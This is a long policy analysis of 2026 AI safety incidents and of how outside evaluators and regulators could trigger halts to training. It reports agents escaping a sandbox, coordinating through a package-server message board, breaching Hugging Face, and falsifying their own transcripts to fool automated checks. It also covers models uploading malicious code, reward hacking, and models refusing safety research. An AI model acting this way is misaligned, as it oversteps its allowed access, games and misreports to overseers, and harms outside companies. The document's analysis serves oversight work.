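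The institute could not determine why Mythos 5 became like this. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for finishing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that reached convenient conclusions. They describe their evidence as relatively indirect because they lacked information about the training process. Testing the idea would require reward settings and training records that outsiders have never seen, and probably new training runs.

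It also could not search the company's records for similar cases. In August it reported no clear indication of such activity outside tests, but an outside body might not have heard of any. The public knows about Mythos 5's other serious incident because Anthropic disclosed it in September. During a different hacking challenge, the model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Anthropic rated the two incidents as comparably serious. OpenAI is the only source for the finding that one of its models suspected a simulation 0.76% of the time during real work inside the company.

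A finding like the July one would work reasonably well as a trigger for halting a model, since a regulator can decide to stop it before anyone knows the cause. Deciding when to let the company start again is harder, because the regulator would want evidence that the company had fixed the cause, and most of that evidence is inside the company.

### The model that Britain did not receive

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to secure software. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had declined to let the British institute test the model before release. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that comparable American organisations had received access.

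This broke with an established practice. The British and American institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described an ongoing partnership in which both institutes had access to its systems at various stages of development. Some of this work concerned misalignment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed instances of sabotage, but two of the Claude models often refused to engage with such research.

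News reports differ over how unusual the refusal was. TNW, citing the Financial Times, called it the first time any major model had been withheld from the institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says only that it was the first time for an Anthropic model. The narrower claim is safer, because the institute works by private agreement and may not disclose every model it requested but did not receive.

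Anthropic gave no public reason. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites the Financial Times' sources, who said the decision caused concern in the British government and at the institute. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, in line with the Trump administration. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Semafor, 2026) describes a fear that only Washington would review the most advanced models.

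Anthropic may have refused because it wanted to avoid another damaging report like the incident report, which the institute had published four weeks before the launch. It may equally have hesitated to send an unreleased model to an institute that was still rebuilding the security of its tests, or followed the wishes of the American government. Nothing the company has published supports one of these explanations over the others, and the order of events is not evidence that the report led to the refusal. Anthropic did accept some outside scrutiny. On 9 September, it announced that METR would investigate the company's own cybersecurity incidents, with wide-ranging access to transcripts and staff. TNW also reports that Anthropic gave the older Mythos 5 to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

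The refusal also withheld a result that would probably have been favorable to Anthropic. When the institute did test Mythos 5.1, the model tried to deliver malicious code in one of 300 runs.

That later test shows that access had resumed in some form by the time the institute reported in October. Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale, and the institute ran it with the cyber classifiers off and read its full reasoning, so Anthropic must have agreed. The institute's December report on monitoring included tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so pre-release access had resumed as well. Neither organisation has explained when access resumed, on what terms, or why. Anthropic may have reversed a policy, or it may decide separately for each model, in which case the institute cannot count on receiving the next one.

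The institute continued to publish findings while it was without the refused model. It tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, and on 28 September it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (UK AISI, 2026), which found that the model carried out such attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The institute can therefore publish an unflattering finding about misalignment in a model that a company has submitted to it. However, the finding did not oblige OpenAI to do anything, and OpenAI might have been less willing to submit the model if such findings were binding.

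### American results that the public cannot read

In late 2024, the US institute that later became CAISI and its British counterpart published joint pre-release evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

In June 2026 CAISI was reportedly told to pause its public reports, but around 23 July the British institute published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. That finding was unlikely to embarrass Washington or an American company, so its publication is weak evidence of what CAISI could publish about misalignment in a model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

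The rules for testing American models before release are also secret. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) explains that a June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to top models up to 30 days before release. If these are calendar days, that is about 21 working days, roughly twice what METR had with Opus 5.5. The government may therefore have more time for testing than any private evaluator.

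The administration declined to publish the framework. Semafor reported in September that prominent organisations from the left and right had written to ask for its release, warning of a loss of public trust. The Information (November 2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government was still refusing in early November. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell which tests the government runs, what result would lead it to object, or whether it looks for misalignment or only for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

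The American government has shown that it can stop a model. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Officials made that decision themselves, without a halt trigger.

### Who has to know for a halt trigger to work

A model can be stopped without the public knowing why, since in principle only the body that enforces the halt needs the finding. By that standard, the American arrangement looks better than the British one, because the British institute publishes its findings but has no power to stop a model.

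A secret trigger is automatic only if officials choose to treat it that way. Suppose CAISI found that a new model sabotaged safety research, and the agreed threshold required a halt. Officials might still let the company proceed because they feared falling behind China or because their own agencies wanted to use the model. Outsiders would be unable to distinguish it from a model that had passed. The company would also learn that the threshold was negotiable, and would have less reason to fix the next problem before testing.

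Like the public, other companies and governments would be unable to see results that only the US government receives. A developer that accepts a halt wants to know that its rivals would have to stop in the same circumstances, and it cannot check that without the results. British ministers could not rely on American test results they were not allowed to read, which is part of what worried officials in September.

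The argument for secrecy is serious, because companies may be more candid with a government that keeps their findings to itself, and because detailed reports on hacking can help attackers. But secrecy protects a company mainly from embarrassment, and the company would lose the same training time in a halt whether or not anyone published the reason. So secrecy would probably encourage much less candour under a halt trigger than it does now.

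A halt trigger therefore needs an informed government that can act, and a public informed enough to notice if it does not. The public would need to know which models the government had received and when, how the tests were set up, what the threshold was and whether the model had crossed it. It would not need working attack code or a company's trade secrets. The British institute's October report came close to this for a single incident. It gave the settings, the number of runs, the rates for each model and excerpts from the models' reasoning, and it removed the details that would have identified the maintainer.

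## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, about two weeks before the British institute's alarm, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the break-in and made it public before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. OpenAI then let three outside researchers investigate, so we can compare what Hugging Face could learn from the damage with what OpenAI's records contained.

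### How the agents got out

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents had no direct internet access, but their sandboxes shared a server that supplied software packages. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By the end of June, agents had used the server to reach the internet and had taken administrator control of it.

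OpenAI's staff saw parts of this. In late May, an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the server. Responders found the takeover the next day and rebuilt the server, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how much the agents were coordinating. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

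Agents were back on the internet within a day. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and on 11 July they began running their own commands on the company's servers. By 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out, they had run code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about an attack on OpenAI's own systems led its staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that its intruder had taken two of the same credentials. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had been involved.

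### If OpenAI had said nothing

The break-in was already public, so OpenAI could have hidden only its own role. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack. Hugging Face did not know which model powered the agents, but the disclosure suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards had been bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards.

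Investigators would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI eventually. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, had hired forensic specialists and had reported the attack to law enforcement. When OpenAI called on 20 July, Hugging Face said its investigation had already turned up the name of OpenAI's package server. This was a strong lead but not proof, since a criminal who had hijacked the server could have left the same trace. California law may also have required OpenAI to report the incident.

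Hugging Face's logs would have been much less useful for establishing misalignment. They recorded what the agents did there, and a criminal's agents could have done the same things under orders. Only OpenAI had the agents' instructions and reasoning, which established that nobody had asked for the attack. Hugging Face also had trouble analysing its evidence because the commercial models it tried refused to process records of a real attack, so it used an open-weight model instead.

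OpenAI had told METR in June about some misbehaviour inside the company, but the breach led it to publish much more. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that security researchers, executives and others in the industry were pressing OpenAI for details. A conference talk in August disclosed the message boards from May, and the technical report followed on 26 August. The LessWrong post *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* calls the breach the only reason outsiders know about OpenAI's severe internal failures, which is a little too strong given the June disclosure to METR.

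A company deciding whether to hide a finding has to estimate *q*, the chance that it will become public anyway. *q* was high for the break-in but probably close to zero for the notes that agents left each other in May.

### Six days at OpenAI's offices

OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms:

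- They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was for two days.
- They had seven agreed questions about events from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI set the dates and added one of the questions.
- They received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and a copy of the main message board.
- They could not query the research model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI stated that it had locked the model away from its own researchers too.
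- OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work.
- They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The outside investigators also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. Such conversations may be harder to arrange in future investigations because OpenAI later dismissed staff linked to this one.

The extra visits changed the findings. On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then some 200 more, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators picked random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them, but most were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much fuller set, in which the investigators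 could identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 random messages. They discovered only after receiving this set that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

The investigators would have missed this if the work had ended after two days as planned, even though no one was dishonest. Checking a sample against an independent record, as they did with the message board, is probably the most useful method for other investigators to copy. It requires a company willing to hand over that record, and OpenAI did so voluntarily.

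The redactions mostly covered technical secrets. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim excerpts in the public version, with others paraphrased. The investigators stated that, apart from redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by those conclusions, but admitted that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by concern that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. The pressure to be tactful would have been much greater if OpenAI had faced a halt.

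### The seven answers

The investigators described all their answers as preliminary.

| Question | Answer | Confidence and open points |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran the internal research model and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol | Fairly confident, though other models may have played a small part. OpenAI redacted some details of the research model's training |
| What were their instructions? | ExploitGym tasks, which allowed only the specified flaw | Fairly confident. Agents may also have treated other agents' requests as instructions |
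| What happened, and in what order? | Agents set up the main board on 8 July, found credentials on 10 July and broke in on 11 July | Most times are estimates. Nobody explained why many agents stopped at once on 12 July |
| What was their reasoning? | They knew the attack was out of scope, but wanted to learn how the test was scored and to help other agents | Less certain, because an AI model classified the motives and the investigators had little time to check |
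| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes, mainly from automated checks. About 7% of transcripts contained falsified entries | They could not rule out subtler tampering |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack | Confident about the scale. Some messages went through other channels |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes. Many of its tasks were impossible, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat | The answer explains the pressure to cheat, but not why the models gave in to it |

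The agents' reasoning is the best evidence that this was misalignment and not a misunderstanding. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out. Three to six considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

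The agents still observed some limits. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another agent, which was deeply involved in the hacking, vetoed the email as social engineering. Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to run risky experiments for the others. This behavior does not fit very well with the simple explanation that the agents wanted only a high score.

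The investigation and OpenAI's own report, published on the same day, differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The investigators' analysis suggested that, in a sample of 100 agents, about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained by cheating. The two motives overlap, so this disagreement may be small.

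The disagreement over tampering is more serious. OpenAI stated that none of the attempts it had observed to manipulate these records had affected the logs its graders or monitors see. But the investigators found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of a command or its output. In one test, the transcript showed a harmless command and a made-up result, while the computer had run something else. Perhaps OpenAI's monitors read different logs from those it gave the investigators. Neither report settles this, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. The falsified entries they found were small and obvious tests, but a regulator who relied on transcripts would want to know which account is right. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

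Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read them. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that a disguised change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had been.

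### METR's own standard for an investigation

METR had published its proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI. It wanted investigators to have access to the models, full transcripts and staff, and to be able to search the training data for similar incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* adds that the most thorough version would include ablation tests, in which a developer removes part of the training data and retrains the model to see whether the behaviour changes.

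The August investigation met the part of this standard that concerned what had happened. Six of its seven questions closely matched ones in the proposal, and the investigators had nearly complete transcripts. It left out three other topics:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it.

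The investigators would have needed to run the research model in new situations to study more harmful behaviour, and to see the training records to study its origins. METR had allowed for narrower investigations that establish basic facts quickly. This was a good one, but it would not have been enough for a regulator deciding whether to lift a halt.

OpenAI published its own analysis of the training, in which its staff searched old chains of thought and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the research model. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a hidden piece of software broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. Attempts to probe forbidden infrastructure also became more common during one run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious kinds, such as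 sharing forbidden data, rose sharply.

This explanation is fairly convincing, and it embarrasses OpenAI enough that it is unlikely to be pure public relations. But it is also a self-report in which OpenAI chose which runs to describe, and checking it was outside the investigators' scope. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but OpenAI's report does not say that CrowdStrike examined the training analysis.

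Some readers thought the terms were much too restrictive. One commenter on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* asked for the kind of access and editorial independence given to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. The investigators, however, called the exercise an excellent precedent. Both views are reasonable, since OpenAI gave more than it had first offered but could have refused at any stage.

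### Anthropic's disclosures

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta said their own models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September. In the best documented of these, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI.

The PyPI disclosure is better evidence of candour than OpenAI's announcement. The public learned about Mythos 5's package from Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's victim had already gone public and had OpenAI's server name in its files. But Anthropic wrote after the Hugging Face breach had put such incidents in the news, and it faced no halt for what it disclosed. In its October alignment assessment, Anthropic was harsh about Mythos 5, but the assessment concerned the attack during the British test, which the UK institute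 had already made public.

METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report from the investigation that Anthropic agreed to in September. So far, Anthropic's account of these incidents has had less outside checking than OpenAI's, even though Anthropic's disclosures were probably more voluntary.

### Apollo's claim about final checkpoints

Apollo Research has argued that tests of a model's final checkpoint could not have caught the conduct at Hugging Face. The timeline mostly supports this. The research model behind 95% of the agents was never meant for release, so no pre-release test would have covered it. Agents also began leaving each other notes during training in May, and by the end of the month some had used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face's platform. A test after training would have come too late to prevent that.

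GPT-5.6 Sol went through pre-release tests, and METR published its summary on 26 June. On the same day, agents inside OpenAI took administrator control of the package server. METR had taken OpenAI's record of catching overt misbehaviour as a sign that the company would probably notice something worse. The next day, OpenAI's on-call staff noticed the message board and let the run continue. METR was right that the company would detect a problem, but the staff did not recognise how serious it was.

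Ordinary test conditions would also have hidden the behaviour. The attack arose from impossible tasks, very long runs and a server that let over a thousand agents talk to each other. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when they had the instructions and software its customers use. With a hundredfold difference, a hypothetical agent that attacks in 5% of runs under research conditions would do so in 0.05% of runs under customer conditions. An evaluator with 500 runs under customer conditions would have only a 22% chance of seeing an attack.

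A final checkpoint can still contain warnings, so Apollo's claim is too strong if it means otherwise. In METR's pre-release test, Sol had already cheated by extracting hidden information about how METR would grade it. The agents in the Hugging Face breach sought similar information, and their behaviour appeared during a test, ExploitGym. An evaluator who gave many copies of a finished model impossible tasks, plenty of time and a way to communicate might well see something similar. But nobody outside OpenAI had a reason to design such a test before July, whereas OpenAI's staff had already seen agents using a message board in May.

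### Which misbehaviour outsiders notice

Outsiders can use an incident as evidence only if someone outside the company notices it and can connect it to a model. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to do both because it is an AI company, uses language models to monitor its own security, and could reconstruct thousands of automated actions in hours. In the British test, an outside developer spotted the malicious code.

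Agents' conduct can go unrecognised even when it reaches other people's systems. The agents' activity on Hugging Face's platform in May led to no public warning, and the public later learned of it from OpenAI. Between 9 and 13 July, agents also stored files using a stranger's account at another company, and OpenAI found no evidence that this had affected that company's systems. A victim is much more likely to investigate a large, clumsy attack than the careful use of one exposed password.

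Most of the other misbehaviour in this case left nothing for outsiders to find. On 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios, including credentials from the company's security monitoring. Some of the agents ran on a different internal model, related to the one that became GPT-6 Astra. That attack had no outside victim to report it, and neither did the cheating that training rewarded, the falsified transcripts or the message boards. Deliberately poor safety research or a model that hides its abilities would be even harder to detect, because even the company might see nothing unusual.

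Waiting for damage also delays action. Hugging Face's announcement came 65 days after the first note on the package server, and a rule that halted training only after harm to an outsider would have let training continue throughout that time. A rule based on what OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June could have stopped the agents two weeks before the break-in, but it would have depended on OpenAI to report an alert that its own responders did not think was serious.

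One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the breach a major warning shot that might be the last. Better containment is one reason it might be. OpenAI has since cut most of its research systems' routes to the internet and isolated agents more strictly. These precautions are sensible and should protect companies like Hugging Face, but they would also keep the next agents with the same tendencies inside OpenAI. Outsiders would learn about those agents only if the company disclosed what happened or gave them access.

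## METR's review of unreleased models at four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their unreleased models five months before the Hugging Face breach, though no incident had forced them to. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers 16 February to 16 March. METR published it on 19 May. It runs to more than 300 pages, according to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

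METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. For example, an agent might use its user's account to start extra copies of itself on the company's computers. METR also asked how well such a deployment would survive if the company tried to find it and shut it down.

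### How the exercise worked

The work had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and could have details removed or made anonymous.
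4. METR wrote the public report. A week before publication it sent the companies a draft, as a notice and not as a request for approval, and made minor changes after their comments.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. But the change did not become standard, since METR still needed OpenAI's approval for its report on GPT-5.6 Sol a month later.

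METR's control of the text was also limited. Companies could not remove its conclusions, but they could withhold facts that supported them. METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that companies had removed a number of interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

A company could also leave the pilot at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not have told the public that it had joined.

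### Why METR assessed companies and not launches

Evaluators usually test one model shortly before its release. In November 2025, METR proposed instead to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into an overview of the industry.

One reason to review unreleased models is that companies already use them internally. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, found that this use begins weeks or months before release. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its public announcement. Some models are never released, such as the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

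The other reason is that a model's surroundings affect how dangerous it is as much as its own tendencies do. The same model is more dangerous in a company that gives it broad permissions and rarely checks what it does. As 80,000 Hours points out, a test of the model alone leaves out the opportunities that the company's systems give it. Assessing on a schedule also means that the evaluator doesn't have to finish before a launch, a deadline that left Apollo with 12 days for Opus 4.6.

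Regular assessments have their own weakness, because a lot can happen between them. METR's assessment window closed on 16 March, and it tentatively planned the next round for late 2026. The first note that an OpenAI agent left for others on the package server dates from 12 May, a week before METR published. The Hugging Face breach and Mythos 5's attack during the British test both came in July. By then, the companies had largely replaced the agents that METR had carefully assessed.

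METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends that, at a minimum, developers test a model for dangerous capabilities before it is widely used inside the company, which the pilot did not require. A rule based on company assessments would probably need to add a check whenever a company starts using a much more capable model internally.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR grouped six key facts under three headings: means (whether agents could take harmful actions), motive (whether they might try), and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

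The agents had considerable capabilities. When progress was easy to check, as in finding software vulnerabilities or making a program faster, they completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. On MirrorCode, a benchmark that requires an agent to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, agents recreated some programs that would take a person weeks.

They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. 80,000 Hours gives a business example of the same weakness. Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access, $5,000 and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs.

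The evidence on motive comes mostly from cheating. METR judged more than 100 solutions to its own tasks to be cheating. How often agents cheat depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. On one programming task, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once METR had made the task hard enough. Companies tend to report lower figures, and 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to easier tasks. According to OpenAI's system card, for instance, GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible programming task 29% of the time. So a company that had to stop training above some rate of cheating could get under the limit by choosing easier tests.

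One of METR's cases helps connect cheating on a test to the more serious act of starting a rogue deployment. Opus 4.6 had instructions to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit left. It wrote in its reasoning that the task called for GPT-3.5 but that the scorer checked only the output. It then found a free model online and used that instead. An agent with a strong drive to finish a task may take computing resources it has no permission to use, such as unauthorised copies of itself.

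This is a modest sort of motive, and METR did not find that agents had a settled wish to escape human control. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The agents often had permissions comparable to those of human employees, which gave them opportunities to cause harm. But the most advanced models needed to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, so the companies had a good chance of noticing a harmful plan. Their monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but outsiders found weaknesses in it.

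METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

The Hugging Face breach fits this fairly well. Impossible tasks drove the agents to break rules, as METR's evidence on motive would suggest. But the breach did not test whether the agents could have survived a determined effort to stop them, because OpenAI did not yet realise how serious the problem was.

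### Where the evidence came from

METR combined its own tests with what the companies told it and what they had already published.

| Question | METR's own tests | What companies told METR | Public documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended tasks | How staff used agents, and how fast progress was | Accounts of how AI performed in real work |
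| Motive | 18 incidents | 2 incidents, shared anonymously | 24 incidents, 21 from Anthropic and 3 from OpenAI |
| Opportunity | Four benchmarks without written reasoning, and experiments on how misleading reasoning can be | The models' architecture, their training and the monitoring of agents | METR lists none |

The middle row is the most useful for judging whether outsiders could replace self-reports. The companies supplied 26 of the 44 incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, either publicly or privately. Without those reports, the list would have had 18 incidents. That number slightly understates what METR can find, because METR picked those 18 as the most interesting of a much larger number of cheating attempts.

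But the 18 all happened in tests, while METR believes that most of the 24 public ones happened in real use. If the companies had said nothing, nearly all the evidence about how agents behave in ordinary work would therefore be missing. Some of what would be lost is also more detailed than anything METR could produce. In one of Anthropic's cases, a model tricked the program that checked its answer and designed the exploit to erase itself afterwards. Anthropic's staff could see that internal features associated with strategic manipulation were active as the model cleaned up.

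The sources also show that candour can make a company look bad. Nearly half the incidents come from three of Anthropic's system cards, 13 of them from the one for Mythos Preview. None of the public incidents comes from Google or Meta. This probably reflects what the companies publish more than how their agents behave, since Google's Gemini models cheated more often than Anthropic's newest models in Gray Swan's later tests. A regulator who counted published incidents would halt Anthropic first, which would teach the company to publish less.

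METR scored each incident for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. It used four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, and Opus 4.7 placed each incident within its tier. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five incidents, the agent took steps that could have fooled its user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR inferred that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

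That last result is weaker than it looks, because somebody has to notice an incident before anyone can record it. An agent that had successfully erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

METR gave little weight to benchmarks that measure a model's tendency to misbehave, and it left tests designed to provoke misalignment out of its list of incidents. This was sensible because models often suspect that they are in such tests. An agent that cheats on a hard programming task has still cheated, even if it knew it was being tested.

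### Taking the companies' word

METR could check some of what the companies told it. For example, a model whose architecture prevents long chains of reasoning without written text should do much worse on hard problems when it cannot write out its reasoning. METR tested this on four benchmarks. Such checks go out of date as new models appear. By December, the UK institute had found that GPT-6 Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems without written working than earlier models could.

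Other answers were much harder to check. The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. Such training could make the reasoning a poor guide to what a model was doing. But a company could truthfully deny intentional training even after an accident like Google's, which METR could not have found without the company's training records.

Some answers were too general to disprove. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* quotes Google's statement that it used AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code" and Anthropic's statement that AI wrote "a large percentage" of its code. Neither statement shows how often an agent worked without a person checking the result.

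In August, the investigators at OpenAI could check the company's transcripts against the agents' message board, but METR had no equivalent record of incidents at the four companies. METR's staff later received employee-like access at Anthropic, which the company announced in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This access may let them check more of the company's answers themselves.

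### Who was missing

The report covers four companies. It omits xAI, whose Grok 4.7 later cheated in about half of Gray Swan's runs, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. It also omits Amazon, although METR says it has piloted risk assessments with Amazon. This omission is not evidence that Amazon withdrew. Companies could leave without public disclosure, so readers cannot tell whether an absent company declined, was never invited or left halfway through.

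The exit option probably made little difference in early 2026, when a company risked only some embarrassment. It would matter a great deal if a finding could stop training. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of participating companies have a problem serious enough to halt training, and that 80% of those leave after reading their private reports, while all the others stay. Only about 8% of the companies in the public report would then have such a problem, and the report would look reassuring mainly because most of the companies with serious problems had left.

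METR said it offered the silent exit and objected to relatively few redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. These concessions were reasonable because nobody had tried this process before and the companies could have refused to join. METR stated that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

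The aim of avoiding comparisons between companies would be the hardest to keep under a halt trigger, because a company that has to stop will want to know how its rivals did. The two incidents that companies shared anonymously would be even less useful to a regulator, who could not halt a company without knowing which one it was.

### A conclusion without numbers

METR did not estimate the probability of a rogue deployment. The word "plausibly" could mean 10% to one reader and 60% to another, which is too imprecise for a rule that stops a company's training.

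A precise figure might well have been worse, though. Cotra, who led the project with Wijk, explains some of the difficulty in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), an essay giving Cotra's personal views. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead because AI might suddenly speed up its own development. Cotra adds that companies' current safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and concludes that outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

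Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies can learn from each other's methods, which they find socially and legally difficult to share in private. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from speed, can join the argument about safety standards. Readers can judge whether the evaluators did good work, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

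METR published transcripts from its own tests, so readers who doubt that an agent cheated can check them. For most of the evidence about real use, however, readers have only the companies' descriptions, which METR notes often contain very little information.

A halt trigger could use METR's distinctions between kinds of rogue deployment instead of probabilities. For example, a regulator might tolerate agents that could start a small rogue deployment but require a halt once agents could keep one running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR's tests of the models would supply much of the evidence about means, but the evidence about opportunity would still depend heavily on the companies' descriptions of their own safeguards. A company close to the threshold would have the most to gain from describing its safeguards too favorably.

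## METR's staff inside Anthropic, and what the public was allowed to read

METR's review of four companies relied heavily on the companies' own descriptions of their safeguards. An evaluator embedded in a company could check such descriptions against the company's records. In September 2026, Anthropic promised METR that kind of access.

### The September pledges

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. Part of the plan was for every leading company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Gyges (2026) quotes this part of the plan in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

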